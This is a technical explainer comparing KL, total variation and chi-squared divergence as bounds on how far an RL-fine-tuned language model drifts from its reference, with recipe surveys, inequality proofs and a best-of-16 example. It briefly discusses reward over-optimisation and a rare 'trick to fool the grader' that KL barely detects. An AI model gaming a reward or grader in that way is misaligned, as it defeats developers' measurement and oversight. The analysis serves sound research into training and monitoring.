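# KL, total variation and chi-squared divergence as bounds on how far a fine-tuned policy moves from its reference model

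## The reference model, the probability ratio and three ways to measure a change

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), total variation distance (TV) and chi-squared divergence (χ²) measure how much two probability distributions differ. Developers of large language models use such measures, mostly KL, to track how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its starting version, and often to limit that movement. The three measures can give very different values for the same change. A change with a very small TV and a modest KL can have a χ² of a thousand.

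### Policy, reference and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a given prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by receiving scores for its own attempts, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. The probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y is π(y|x).

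Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, often one already trained to follow instructions by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning). Developers keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference model, π_ref. The policy π is identical to π_ref at the first step, and training updates only π.

The updates depend on a reward r(x, y), a number that scores a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction is the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the response, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Both are proxy rewards, meaning that they approximate what the designers want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed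 as Bayesian inference*, stress that a reward model can fit human judgements only imperfectly, and that training can find and exploit texts that score highly by accident. An answer checker is usually a better proxy, but bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer.

The standard objective for the policy is expected reward minus β times KL:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts from the training set and over responses that the policy generates. KL(π ‖ π_ref), defined below, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. At β = 0.05, a policy with a KL of 2 must gain more than 0.1 in average reward to score higher than the reference model on this objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the reward usually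 arrives once, at the end of a response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens as differences between two log-probabilities.

The first reason textbooks give for penalising a policy's movement away from its reference model is that the reward is imperfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without the penalty, maximising the reward can collapse the policy onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The reference model was not optimised against that reward model, so it has not learned to exploit those errors, and the probabilities it assigns to responses act as a check on the policy.

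Korbak and colleagues make a different argument, which would hold even if the reward were perfect. Expected reward alone is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. A model that answered every request for a story with the same excellent story would be optimal by this measure, even though nobody wants such a model. They note that researchers had already observed this kind of degeneration, as a loss of fluency and diversity, in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. With the KL term added, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses instead of one.

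Forgetting is another problem that the penalty should mitigate, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which lists it with reward over-optimisation and language drift, where a model's text moves away from ordinary language. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective makes no reference to the base model when β = 0. Nothing in the objective then protects abilities that the training reward doesn't test.

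A penalty is one way to impose a divergence budget, an upper limit on how far the policy may move. Fixing the penalty's coefficient, β, does not fix the distance the policy moves. The first work to apply RLHF to language models instead set a target for that distance. As Lambert describes it in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, the controller raises β slightly at the next step if the measured KL is above the target and lowers it if the KL is below, by at most 2 per cent each time. Runs from different random seeds then end at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. Lambert says later practice went back to a small constant β, or to no KL term.

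### Whether current recipes keep the penalty

Whether a training recipe uses KL regularisation towards a reference policy depends a lot on where the reward comes from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, present in most implementations as of 2026. For reasoning models and agents that learn from verifiable rewards, some recipes from 2025 and 2026 include it, but several prominent ones leave it out.

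The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), whose objective includes β times the KL to the reference. The model is trained with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains its specialist models with settings close to the company's earlier work, then merges more than ten of them into one model by minimising the KL from that model to each specialist. Minimising KL at this stage moves the model towards the specialists rather than keeping it near its starting point.

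The developers of GLM-5, another large open model, removed the KL term from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). They also report that training on one objective after another can erode earlier skills, and they add a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints to recover them. They seem to have partly replaced a penalty that limits forgetting during training with a repair afterwards, though the report doesn't describe it that way.

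The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) likewise lists a KL coefficient of zero in the model card for *tmax 9b*, a model for agents that work in a computer terminal. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team chose the higher reward. He also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. These recipes still limit how far the policy moves from the rollout policy, the recent version of the model that generated the current batch of samples. Ai2 measures this distance with a form of TV and sets a threshold of 0.1.

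Some papers omit the KL term mainly for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, drops it because the policy and the reference did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, keeps the penalty but notes that many RLVR pipelines have dropped it for efficiency. *GUI-Libra*'s reward compares each action with one that a demonstrator took. A match is good evidence that the action is correct, but a mismatch could be a mistake or another valid way to do the task. Because the reward is such an uncertain proxy for correctness, the case for staying near the reference is closer to the one in RLHF.

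Papers that keep the penalty set it at very different strengths. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04 as a common value with verifiable rewards and treats β = 1 as a stress test. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a default of 0.001. In an experiment there, the model trained at 0.001 was as capable as one trained with plain GRPO, but no more compatible with the frozen checkpoint that the penalty was supposed to keep it near. At 0.1, the model stayed closer to the checkpoint's predictions, but its capability fell by more than five percentage points.

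*CARE-RFT* (2026) found a similar tradeoff on different measures. Models trained with a KL penalty kept their calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) and their factual reliability, while models trained without one gained more on a mathematics benchmark. Developers who drop the penalty are probably right that doing so improves benchmark scores, but it is less clear that they are measuring everything they lose.

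The policy remains partly constrained even without the KL penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that learning from the model's own samples keeps each update close, in KL, to the policy just before it. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained at β = 0, in which the reward climbs while KL to the reference rises and then fluctuates. The developers kept logging KL even though it wasn't part of the objective. Many recipes still measure KL after dropping the penalty, so what a given KL value can leave out matters both when KL is penalized and when it is only monitored.

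### The probability ratio

All the measures compare policy and reference through one quantity, the probability ratio

w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

which is how many times likelier a response has become. A ratio of 1 means no change, 2 means that the policy gives the response twice as often as the reference does, and 0 means that the policy has stopped giving it.

The average of w over responses from the reference is always 1, because each response contributes π_ref × w, which is π, and the probabilities in π add up to 1. If some ratios rise above 1, others have to fall below it. But each ratio is weighted by its reference probability, so a response that the reference almost never gives can have an enormous ratio while the other ratios fall by too little to notice.

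The penalised objective has an exact solution, which both Korbak and colleagues and Lambert derive, and it shows how β acts on w:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum, then, w = exp(r/β)/Z. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong response by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 70 billion at β = 0.04. Training rarely gets to the optimum, so these are statements about what the penalty would tolerate and not about what happens in a run. There is a ceiling, too. If the reference already gets the reward with probability p, no rewarded response can end up with a ratio above 1/p, because the policy's probabilities can't sum to more than 1. On a problem that the reference solves half the time,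 w stays below 2 however weak the penalty. Very large ratios can arise only where the reward is something that the reference almost never obtains.

### Total variation, KL and chi-squared as averages over the ratio

Sason and Verdú (2016), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, treat all these measures as members of one family. To get a member, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average f(w) over responses from the reference. Write E_ref for that average, and E_π for the average over responses from the policy. Then:

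TV = ½ · E_ref[ |w − 1| ]

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ w log w ] = E_π[ log w ]

χ² = E_ref[ (w − 1)² ] = E_π[ w ] − 1

The second form of KL follows because multiplying a reference probability by w gives the policy probability, so the average of w × (any quantity) under the reference equals that quantity's average under the policy. The same step works for χ². Expanding the square gives E_ref[w²] − 2·E_ref[w] + 1, which equals E_ref[w²] − 1 because w averages 1 under the reference. Since E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], χ² = E_π[w] − 1.

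TV, the easiest of the three to interpret, is the share of probability that has moved. It is also the largest change in the probability of any event. If TV is 0.08, no category of response, however defined, can have become more than 8 percentage points more or less common. KL is the average log-ratio over the responses the policy produces. χ² is the average ratio over those same responses, minus 1, so it is nearly KL without the logarithm. Most of the difference between KL and χ² in language-model training comes from the logarithm.

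One wrinkle is that w log w is negative for ratios between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to read as a cost. Sason and Verdú also give the version w log w − w + 1, which is never negative. It leads to the same KL, since the extra part, 1 − w, averages to zero. With that version one can put the functions side by side:

| Ratio w | TV: ½·abs(w − 1) | KL: w log w − w + 1 | χ²: (w − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
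| 1.16 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 14 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5,900 | 1.0 million |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 12.8 million | 1.0 trillion |

For large w, the function behind TV grows linearly, the one behind KL grows as w log w, and the one behind χ² grows as w². Doubling a large ratio therefore doubles the TV function, slightly more than doubles the KL one, and quadruples the χ² one.

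Near w = 1 the picture is different. There the KL function is close to ½(w − 1)², so if every ratio stays near 1, KL is close to half of χ² and the two carry nearly the same information. They part company only when some ratios get large. (General inequalities between the measures, such as Pinsker's, which bounds TV by the square root of half the KL, hold with no condition on the ratios.)

All logarithms are natural, so KL is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. TV runs from 0 to 1. Sason and Verdú leave out the factor ½, so their values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. χ² is the average of (w − 1)², as Sason and Verdú define it. Some papers put a factor ½ in front, which halves every χ² value and changes what a penalty coefficient means, so two papers' numbers are directly comparable only if their definitions match. Unless the text states otherwise, a divergence refers to whole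 responses to one prompt, and the divergence for a set of prompts is the average over those prompts. Nobody can sum over all possible responses of a real model, so the KL values that developers report are estimates from samples.

### The direction of KL

KL is not symmetric. The training objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages log w over responses from the policy. Papers on reinforcement learning call this reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages −log w over responses from the reference. Reverse KL heavily penalizes making the reference's rare responses common and lightly penalizes making its common responses rare, while forward KL does the opposite.

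Suppose the policy stops giving a kind of answer that makes up a thousandth of the reference's output, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. The probability ratio for every other answer rises to 1/0.999. The reverse KL is only 0.001 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the reference still gives answers to which the policy assigns probability zero. Even if the policy stopped producing half of the reference's output, the reverse KL would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

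Now suppose instead that the policy gives an answer that the reference never gives in a thousandth of cases. The reverse KL is then infinite and the forward KL is 0.001. The training objective uses the reverse KL, so it penalizes new behaviour heavily and the loss of old behaviour only lightly. This is sensible if the aim is to stop a model from doing things its predecessor would not do.

Reference probabilities of exactly zero hardly ever arise in this setting, because a language model's output layer gives every token at least a little probability. As the reference probability becomes very small, the KL penalty grows without bound, but only logarithmically. A response a million times more likely under the fine-tuned policy than under the reference has a log-ratio of 13.8. At β = 1, the resulting penalty would swamp a reward of 1, but it is only 0.55 at β = 0.04 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. *CARE-RFT*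 objects that the unbounded penalty overwhelms the reward and forbids exploration of anything unlikely under the reference, but "forbids" seems too strong for the coefficients in common use.

Lambert connects the two directions of KL to two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from a fixed set of examples, and minimising its loss amounts to minimising a forward KL from the data to the model, so the model has to cover everything in the data. Reinforcement learning draws its samples from the policy, and maximising the penalised objective amounts to minimising a reverse KL from the policy to π_best, the reward-tilted reference above. Reverse KL penalises only what the policy produces, so the policy can settle on a few high-reward regions and neglect others. Yet Lambert cites experiments in which reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance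 on the new task, because learning from its own samples tended to lead the model to solutions near its starting point. He warns against inferring from the reverse KL that reinforcement learning should forget more, because that reasoning assumes a model whose distribution has a single peak.

### Two test policies

Two artificial policies make the differences concrete. Their KL is almost the same, and they differ in nearly every other way.

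The broad shift slightly changes the probability of every response. The reference's responses are split into two groups, such as more formal and less formal answers, each with total probability one half. The policy multiplies the probability of every response in the first group by 1.16 and in the second by 0.84.

The rare spike makes one response far more likely and barely changes the probabilities of the others. With probability 0.999, the policy draws its response from the reference. With the remaining probability, α = 0.001, it gives one particular response, which the reference gives with probability q = 10⁻⁹. A single long text would normally have a far lower probability than that, so it is better to think of a kind of response, such as any answer that uses a certain trick to fool the grader. If the policy draws responses of that kind in the same proportions as the reference, all the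 values below stay the same.

| | Broad shift | Rare spike |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), in nats | 0.0129 | 0.0128 |
| χ² | 0.0256 | 1,000 |
| Largest ratio | 1.16 | about 1,000,000 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π), in nats | 0.0130 | 0.0010 |

In the broad shift, every ratio differs from 1 by 0.16, so TV is 0.16/2 = 0.08 and χ² is 0.16² = 0.0256. KL is ½(1.16 log 1.16 + 0.84 log 0.84) = 0.01286, which is close to half of χ², as expected when all ratios are near 1.

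For the rare spike, the ratio is 1 − α = 0.999 on every ordinary response, and on the spike it is α/q + 1 − α, or about α/q, a million. Working through the definitions:

TV = α(1 − q) ≈ α

KL ≈ α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log(1 − α) ≈ α log(α/q) − α

χ² = α²(1/q − 1) ≈ α²/q

The approximations hold when α is small and q is much smaller than α. Substituting the values gives KL = 0.001 × 13.8 − 0.001 = 0.0128 and χ² = 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹ = 1,000.

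These two very different policies have the same KL because the spike response's large ratio is offset by its rarity under the reference model. KL is the average of w log w − w + 1 over responses sampled from the reference. For the broad shift, this average is 0.0129. At the spike, where w = 1,000,000, the function equals 12.8 million, about a billion times larger, but the reference gives that response only once in a billion samples. The numbers 1.16, 0.001 and 10⁻⁹ were chosen to make the KLs match, but similar pairs exist at any KL value.

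This cancellation fails for TV and χ², in opposite directions. The function behind TV is only about six million times larger at the spike than in the broad shift, which is not enough to offset the spike's rarity of one in a billion. By TV, the spike is the smaller change by a factor of 80. The function behind χ² is about 39 trillion times larger at the spike, so even after dividing by a billion, the spike is the larger change by a factor of 39,000.

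Out of 1,000 responses sampled from the policy with the rare spike, about 999 have a log-ratio of −0.001 and one has a log-ratio of 13.8, so the average comes almost entirely from a single response. Out of 1,000 sampled from the policy with the broad shift, 580 have a log-ratio of +0.148 and 420 have −0.174, and these largely cancel. The average is 0.013 nats in both cases, so a developer who sees only that number can't distinguish a slight change of tone from a new behaviour that appears once in a thousand responses and that the reference model practically never showed. Averaging w without the logarithm does separate the two cases, giving 1.0256 for the broad shift and about 1,001 for the rare spike. Reversing the direction of KL wouldn't help, because forward KL is 0.0010 for the spike, a thirteenth of its value for the broad shift.

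The formulas also show that KL depends only weakly on how rare the new behaviour is under the reference. With α fixed at 0.001 and q at one in a million, KL is 0.0059 nats and χ² is about 1. At one in a billion they are 0.0128 and 1,000, and at one in a trillion they are 0.0197 and a million. Each thousandfold drop in q multiplies χ² by a thousand but adds only 0.0069 nats to KL, while TV stays at 0.001.

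## The inequalities that link total variation, KL and chi-squared

Although KL does not determine TV or χ², as the two test policies show, it puts a ceiling on TV and a floor under χ². For any policy and any reference,

2·TV² ≤ KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

An upper bound on one quantity in this chain also bounds the quantities to its left, but not those to its right. If χ² is at most 0.1, KL is at most log 1.1, or 0.095 nats, and TV is at most 0.22.

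### Pinsker's inequality, by reduction to two outcomes

Pinsker's inequality, usually written TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds total variation in terms of KL. Sason and Verdú point out that it doesn't appear in Pinsker's own work, where combining two bounds gives only a weaker version, with a constant about 200 times smaller. Csiszár and Kullback proved the modern form, and Kemperman found it independently a little later.

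The proof starts by sorting all responses into two bins. Bin A holds the responses that have become likelier (w > 1), and the other bin holds the rest. Write p for the probability of A under the policy and q for its probability under the reference. No event's probability changes more than A's, so TV = p − q. Now forget the responses and keep only the names of the bins. TV stays the same, and KL becomes

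kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence kl(p, q) can't be more than the original KL. Over the reference's responses in A, the average of w is p/q. Since w log w is convex, its average over those responses is at least (p/q) log(p/q). Multiplying by q shows that the responses in A contribute at least p log(p/q) to the original KL, which is the first term of kl(p, q). The same argument for the responses outside A gives the second term. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (George, Zheng and Bansal, 2024) explains the inequality by the idea that altering an object that carries information can only lose information.

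It remains to show that kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². With q fixed, the derivative of kl with respect to p is log[ p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) ], and both kl and this derivative are zero at p = q. The second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4 because p(1 − p) is never more than ¼. Integrating twice from q to p gives kl(p, q) ≥ ½ · 4 · (p − q)² = 2(p − q)². So KL ≥ kl(p, q) ≥ 2·TV².

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when bin A has about half of the probability and the change is small, because the second derivative in the proof equals 4 only at p = ½. In the broad shift, q is 0.50 and p is 0.58, and Pinsker gives TV ≤ 0.0802 when the true value is 0.08. The rare spike has the same KL, so the bound is again 0.080, but the true value is 0.001, which makes the bound 80 times too large. Here bin A contains only the spike, with q = 10⁻⁹ and p = 0.001. The second derivative is 1,000 or more over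 that whole range, so the bound becomes very loose when the proof replaces it with 4.

A sharper inequality, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, recovers part of the loss. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give it a short proof by the same reduction to two outcomes:

KL ≥ φ(q) · TV², with φ(q) = log((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q)

The factor φ is 2 at q = ½, where the formula reduces to Pinsker's, and it grows roughly like log(1/q) as q gets small. No larger factor works for every p, since the two-outcome inequality holds with equality at p = 1 − q. At q = 10⁻⁹ the factor is 20.7, and the bound on the spike's TV falls from 0.080 to 0.025, which is still 25 times the true value. Using this bound also requires knowing q.

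### The log-chi-squared bound and the Rényi family

The second link takes one line. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

KL = E_π[ log w ] ≤ log E_π[ w ] = log(1 + χ²)

The last link in the chain is just log(1 + z) ≤ z.

Jensen's inequality holds with equality when w takes a single value on everything the policy produces. This happens when the policy is the reference conditioned on an event, which removes every response outside the event and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Sampling from the reference until a checker accepts the answer gives such a policy, as does taking the limit of π_best for a right-or-wrong reward as β goes to zero. If the reference passes the check a quarter of the time, w is 4 on accepted responses and 0 on the others, so χ² is 3, and both KL and log(1 + χ²)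 are log 4, or 1.39 nats.

If the event is very likely, the last inequality is also nearly exact. A policy that drops a thousandth of the reference's probability mass and renormalizes the rest has a KL of 0.0010005 and a χ² of 0.0010010. Sason and Verdú show that, because of this near-equality, KL ≤ c·χ² does not hold in general for any constant c below 1.

For small changes that go both up and down, like the broad shift, log(1 + χ²) is about twice the KL, because KL is about half of χ² near w = 1. George and colleagues stress that every divergence built from a smooth f, not just KL, is close to a fixed multiple of χ² when the two distributions nearly coincide. For the rare spike, by contrast, log(1 + χ²) is 540 times the KL.

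Both sides of the Jensen inequality are kinds of average. The exponential of KL is the geometric mean of w over the policy's responses, and 1 + χ² is the arithmetic mean. Rényi divergences extend the pair to a family with one member for each positive order a:

D_a = log E_π[ w^(a−1) ] / (a − 1)

This is the logarithm of the power mean of w with exponent a − 1. It approaches KL as a approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at a = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as a goes to infinity.

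The divergence never falls as the order rises, because power means never fall as the exponent rises. To see this for two positive exponents s < t, apply Jensen's inequality to the convex function z^(t/s), which gives E_π[w^t] ≥ (E_π[w^s])^(t/s), and take the t-th root. Letting s shrink to zero brings in the geometric mean. Therefore

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(largest w)

Sason and Verdú obtain the log-chi-squared bound from this ordering. Between orders 1 and 2 the two test policies separate quickly:

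| Rényi order | Broad shift | Rare spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0129 | 0.0128 |
| 1.1 | 0.0141 | 0.0288 |
| 1.5 | 0.0191 | 1.38 |
| 2 (log(1 + χ²)) | 0.0253 | 6.91 |
| infinity (log of the largest w) | 0.148 | 13.8 |

Raising the order from 1 to 1.1 doubles the value for the spike but increases the value for the broad shift by only a tenth. At order 1.5, the spike's value is more than a hundred times its KL. The insensitivity to rare, very large ratios is therefore particular to order 1, and an order lower than that of χ² is enough to avoid it.

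### Limits on TV when KL or chi-squared is large

TV never exceeds 1. Once KL reaches 2, Pinsker's bound √(KL/2) is 1 or more and gives no information. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers that range:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Its right-hand side stays below 1 however large KL gets. To prove it, take the smaller of π and π_ref for each response and add these up. The total is 1 − TV, the probability that the two distributions share. The larger of the two, added up the same way, gives 1 + TV. For each response, smaller times larger is π · π_ref, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

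(1 − TV)(1 + TV) ≥ ( Σ √(π · π_ref) )²

The sum on the right is the average of w^(−1/2) under the policy, which is at least e^(−KL/2) by Jensen's inequality. Squaring gives 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the result.

Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber give the same upper bound on TV, about 0.89, where KL/2 = 1 − e^(−KL), at a KL of about 1.594 nats. Pinsker is tighter below that KL, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above it. At a KL of 5 nats, Bretagnolle–Huber gives TV ≤ 0.9966.

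A total variation limit of 0.9966 guarantees an overlap of only a third of a per cent, which is a very weak guarantee about a fine-tuned model. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, mentions that the inequality is useful in proofs that no statistical method can have an error below some level. Such proofs need the two distributions to overlap a little, and the exact amount hardly matters. Sason adds that a bound by Vajda is slightly tighter everywhere.

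Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove another version, TV ≤ 1 − 0.69·e^(−KL), where 0.69 approximates e^(−1/e) and improves on an original factor of one half. This bound is loose for tiny changes, since it allows a TV of 0.31 even at a KL of zero. But it is tighter than the square-root version above about 0.22 nats, and tighter than Pinsker above about 1.34 nats. At large KL, it can't be improved much. When the policy is the reference conditioned on an event, the overlap 1 − TV is exactly e^(−KL), so the bound guarantees about 69 per cent of the actual overlap.

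χ² limits TV directly. The mean of |w − 1| is at most its root mean square, so

TV = ½ · E_ref[ |w − 1| ] ≤ ½ · √χ²

Bounding total variation through KL gives √(χ²/2), which is about 1.4 times the direct limit of ½√χ². For the χ² of 0.1 above, the direct limit is 0.16 and the limit through KL is 0.22. The direct inequality is exact when |w − 1| is the same for every response, as in the broad shift, where |w − 1| is 0.16 and total variation is half that, 0.08.

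From χ² = 4 upwards this bound is empty as well. Sason and Verdú list a companion that applies once TV is above one half, and for any χ² of 1 or more it gives

TV ≤ χ² / (1 + χ²)

Both bounds follow from merging the outcomes into two bins. The merged χ² is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), so the original χ² is at least TV²/(q(1 − q)). The denominator is at most ¼, which gives χ² ≥ 4·TV² and hence the first bound. For the second, q = p − TV can't exceed 1 − TV. When TV is above one half, q is therefore below one half, so the denominator is at most TV(1 − TV) and χ² ≥ TV/(1 − TV). This bound is an equality when the policy is the reference conditioned on an event with probability below one half. For the rare spike it gives only TV ≤ 0.999, which is too loose to be useful.

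### Why no general inequality runs the other way

A small TV does not guarantee a small KL, nor does a small KL guarantee a small χ². The rare spike is a counterexample to both. When the spike has probability α under the policy and q under the reference, TV is about α, KL is about α log(α/q) − α, and χ² is about α²/q.

With α fixed at 0.001, KL slowly grows without limit as q shrinks, and reaches 1 nat when q is about 10⁻⁴³⁸. Long responses can have probabilities this small. A specific 1,000-token text has roughly this probability if each token has a probability of about 0.37 under the reference model. A policy that produces one such text once in a thousand responses has a TV of 0.001 and a KL of about 1 nat.

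If α shrinks along with q, KL can become arbitrarily small while χ² grows without bound. For example, when α is one in a million and q is 10⁻²⁰, KL is about 0.00003 nats and χ² is 100 million.

Sason and Verdú explain this by comparing the functions of w that define the divergences. If one function is at most c times another at every ratio w, the same holds for their averages, and so for the divergences. The KL function w log w − w + 1 is never more than the χ² function (w − 1)², so KL ≤ χ². No constant c works in the other direction, because (w − 1)² outgrows w log w. They also show that, for smooth functions like these two, the best constant from this comparison can't be improved. Their proof uses the rare spike again, this time as a pair of two-outcome distributions in which one outcome has a tiny reference probability and is a fixed number of times likelier under the other distribution.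 Although this case looks contrived, it determines which inequalities can hold.

A reverse form of Pinsker's inequality, which Sason and Verdú credit to Csiszár and Talata, holds for distributions with finitely many outcomes: KL ≤ 4·TV² / (the smallest reference probability). This bound is useful for a coin or a die, but a language model's smallest reference probability belongs to some nonsensical string of tokens and is so small that dividing by it makes the bound too large to be useful.

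### Reverse inequalities when the ratio has a limit

Things improve if no response becomes more than M times likelier. Consider the χ² function divided by the KL function, at each ratio w. Sason and Verdú show that this quotient increases with w. If w never exceeds M, the quotient is never above its value at M, and averaging over the reference's responses gives

χ² ≤ KL · (M − 1)² / (M log M − M + 1)

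The factor in front of KL depends heavily on M:

| Largest ratio M | χ² is at most |
|---|---|
| 1.16 | 2.1 × KL |
| 2 | 2.6 × KL |
| 10 | 5.8 × KL |
| 100 | 27 × KL |
| 1,000,000 | 78,000 × KL |

The rare spike attains the bound almost exactly. Multiplying its KL of 0.0128 by 78,000 gives its χ² of 1,000, and before rounding, the bound exceeds χ² by about 0.004 per cent. Nearly all of its KL and χ² come from one response whose ratio is M, so the quotient of the averages is almost equal to the quotient at M. Sason and Verdú note that their factor is the best possible for a given range of ratios. It improves on an earlier factor of 2M, which at M = 100 would allow χ² to be 200 times the KL instead of 27.

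If w is at most M, a small TV also limits KL and χ². Between 1 and M, the convex function w log w lies below the straight line joining its end points, and below 1 it is never positive. Averaging over the reference model gives KL ≤ TV · M log M / (M − 1). Because w averages 1, χ² equals E_ref[ w(w − 1) ]. Ratios below 1 add nothing positive to this average, and elsewhere the factor w is at most M, so χ² ≤ M · TV. For the spike, the bounds are 0.0138 on KL and 1,000 on χ², and the true values are 0.0128 and 1,000.

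KL doesn't give a value for M, and the penalised objective gives one only in theory. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy has w ≤ exp(1/β). The factor linking χ² to KL is then about 3 at β = 1, about 2,400 at β = 0.1 and about 3 billion at β = 0.04. With the weak penalties in current recipes, the reverse bound holds but is too loose to be of much use.

A limit on every single ratio is also more than one needs. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, works out the exact condition for a similar reverse bound. It concerns the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all responses of (√π − √π_ref)², which is never more than KL and never more than 2, so that a rare event can't inflate it. KL can be much larger than the squared Hellinger distance, and Kaji shows where the difference comes from:

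KL ≤ 3 · (squared Hellinger distance) + E_π[ log w, counting only responses with w > 4 ]

KL is also at least a third of the second term, so a reverse bound holds exactly when the squared Hellinger distance controls that term. (Any fixed threshold above 1 would work in place of 4.) For the rare spike, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.001 and the second term is 0.0138, all of it from the spike. Kaji's result doesn't cover χ², but it does show that reverse bounds fail because of responses with large ratios, and that the effect of these responses depends on how often the policy gives them.

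### Best-of-16 sampling

Unlike the two test policies, best-of-n sampling is a method people use, and all of its divergences can be worked out by hand. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. It involves no training, but the kept response follows a new distribution, which can be treated as the policy.

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Give each response its rank u, the share of the reference's responses that score below it. Under the reference, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, and differentiating gives the ratio:

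w = n · u^(n−1)

Every divergence is now an integral over u. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

For n = 16, the KL is 1.835 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 7.26. The ratio passes 1 at u = 0.831, so the responses that become more likely are the top 17 per cent by score. Their share of the probability rises from 17 to 95 per cent, and the difference, 0.78, is the TV. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) tabulates closed forms for these and several other divergences.

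| Best-of-16 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL | log n − (n − 1)/n | 1.835 |
| Rényi order 2 | log(1 + χ²) | 2.11 |
| Log of the largest ratio | log n | 2.77 |
| TV | direct calculation | 0.78 |
| Limit on TV from χ² | χ²/(1 + χ²) | 0.88 |
| Gerchinovitz and colleagues' limit on TV | 1 − 0.69·e^(−KL) | 0.89 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV | √(1 − e^(−KL)) | 0.92 |
| Pinsker limit on TV | √(KL/2) | 0.96 |

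The example's KL of 1.835 nats is just past the crossover, so Bretagnolle–Huber gives a slightly tighter bound than Pinsker. From n = 20 onwards, KL is above 2 and Pinsker's bound exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains total variation. The bound ½√χ² already exceeds 1 at n = 16, where it is 1.35.

Best-of-16 has a KL over a hundred times larger than the rare spike's, but a smaller χ². Its three Rényi values are close together because no response can become more than 16 times as likely, however high its score. With M = 16, the reverse inequality gives χ² ≤ 14.1, about twice the true value. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has no such built-in cap, so a given KL is less informative about it than about a best-of-n policy.

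Papers on alignment long treated the KL formula for best-of-n sampling as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples are drawn, KL cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, which is its value when the better output is always chosen. The formula gives 1.835 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

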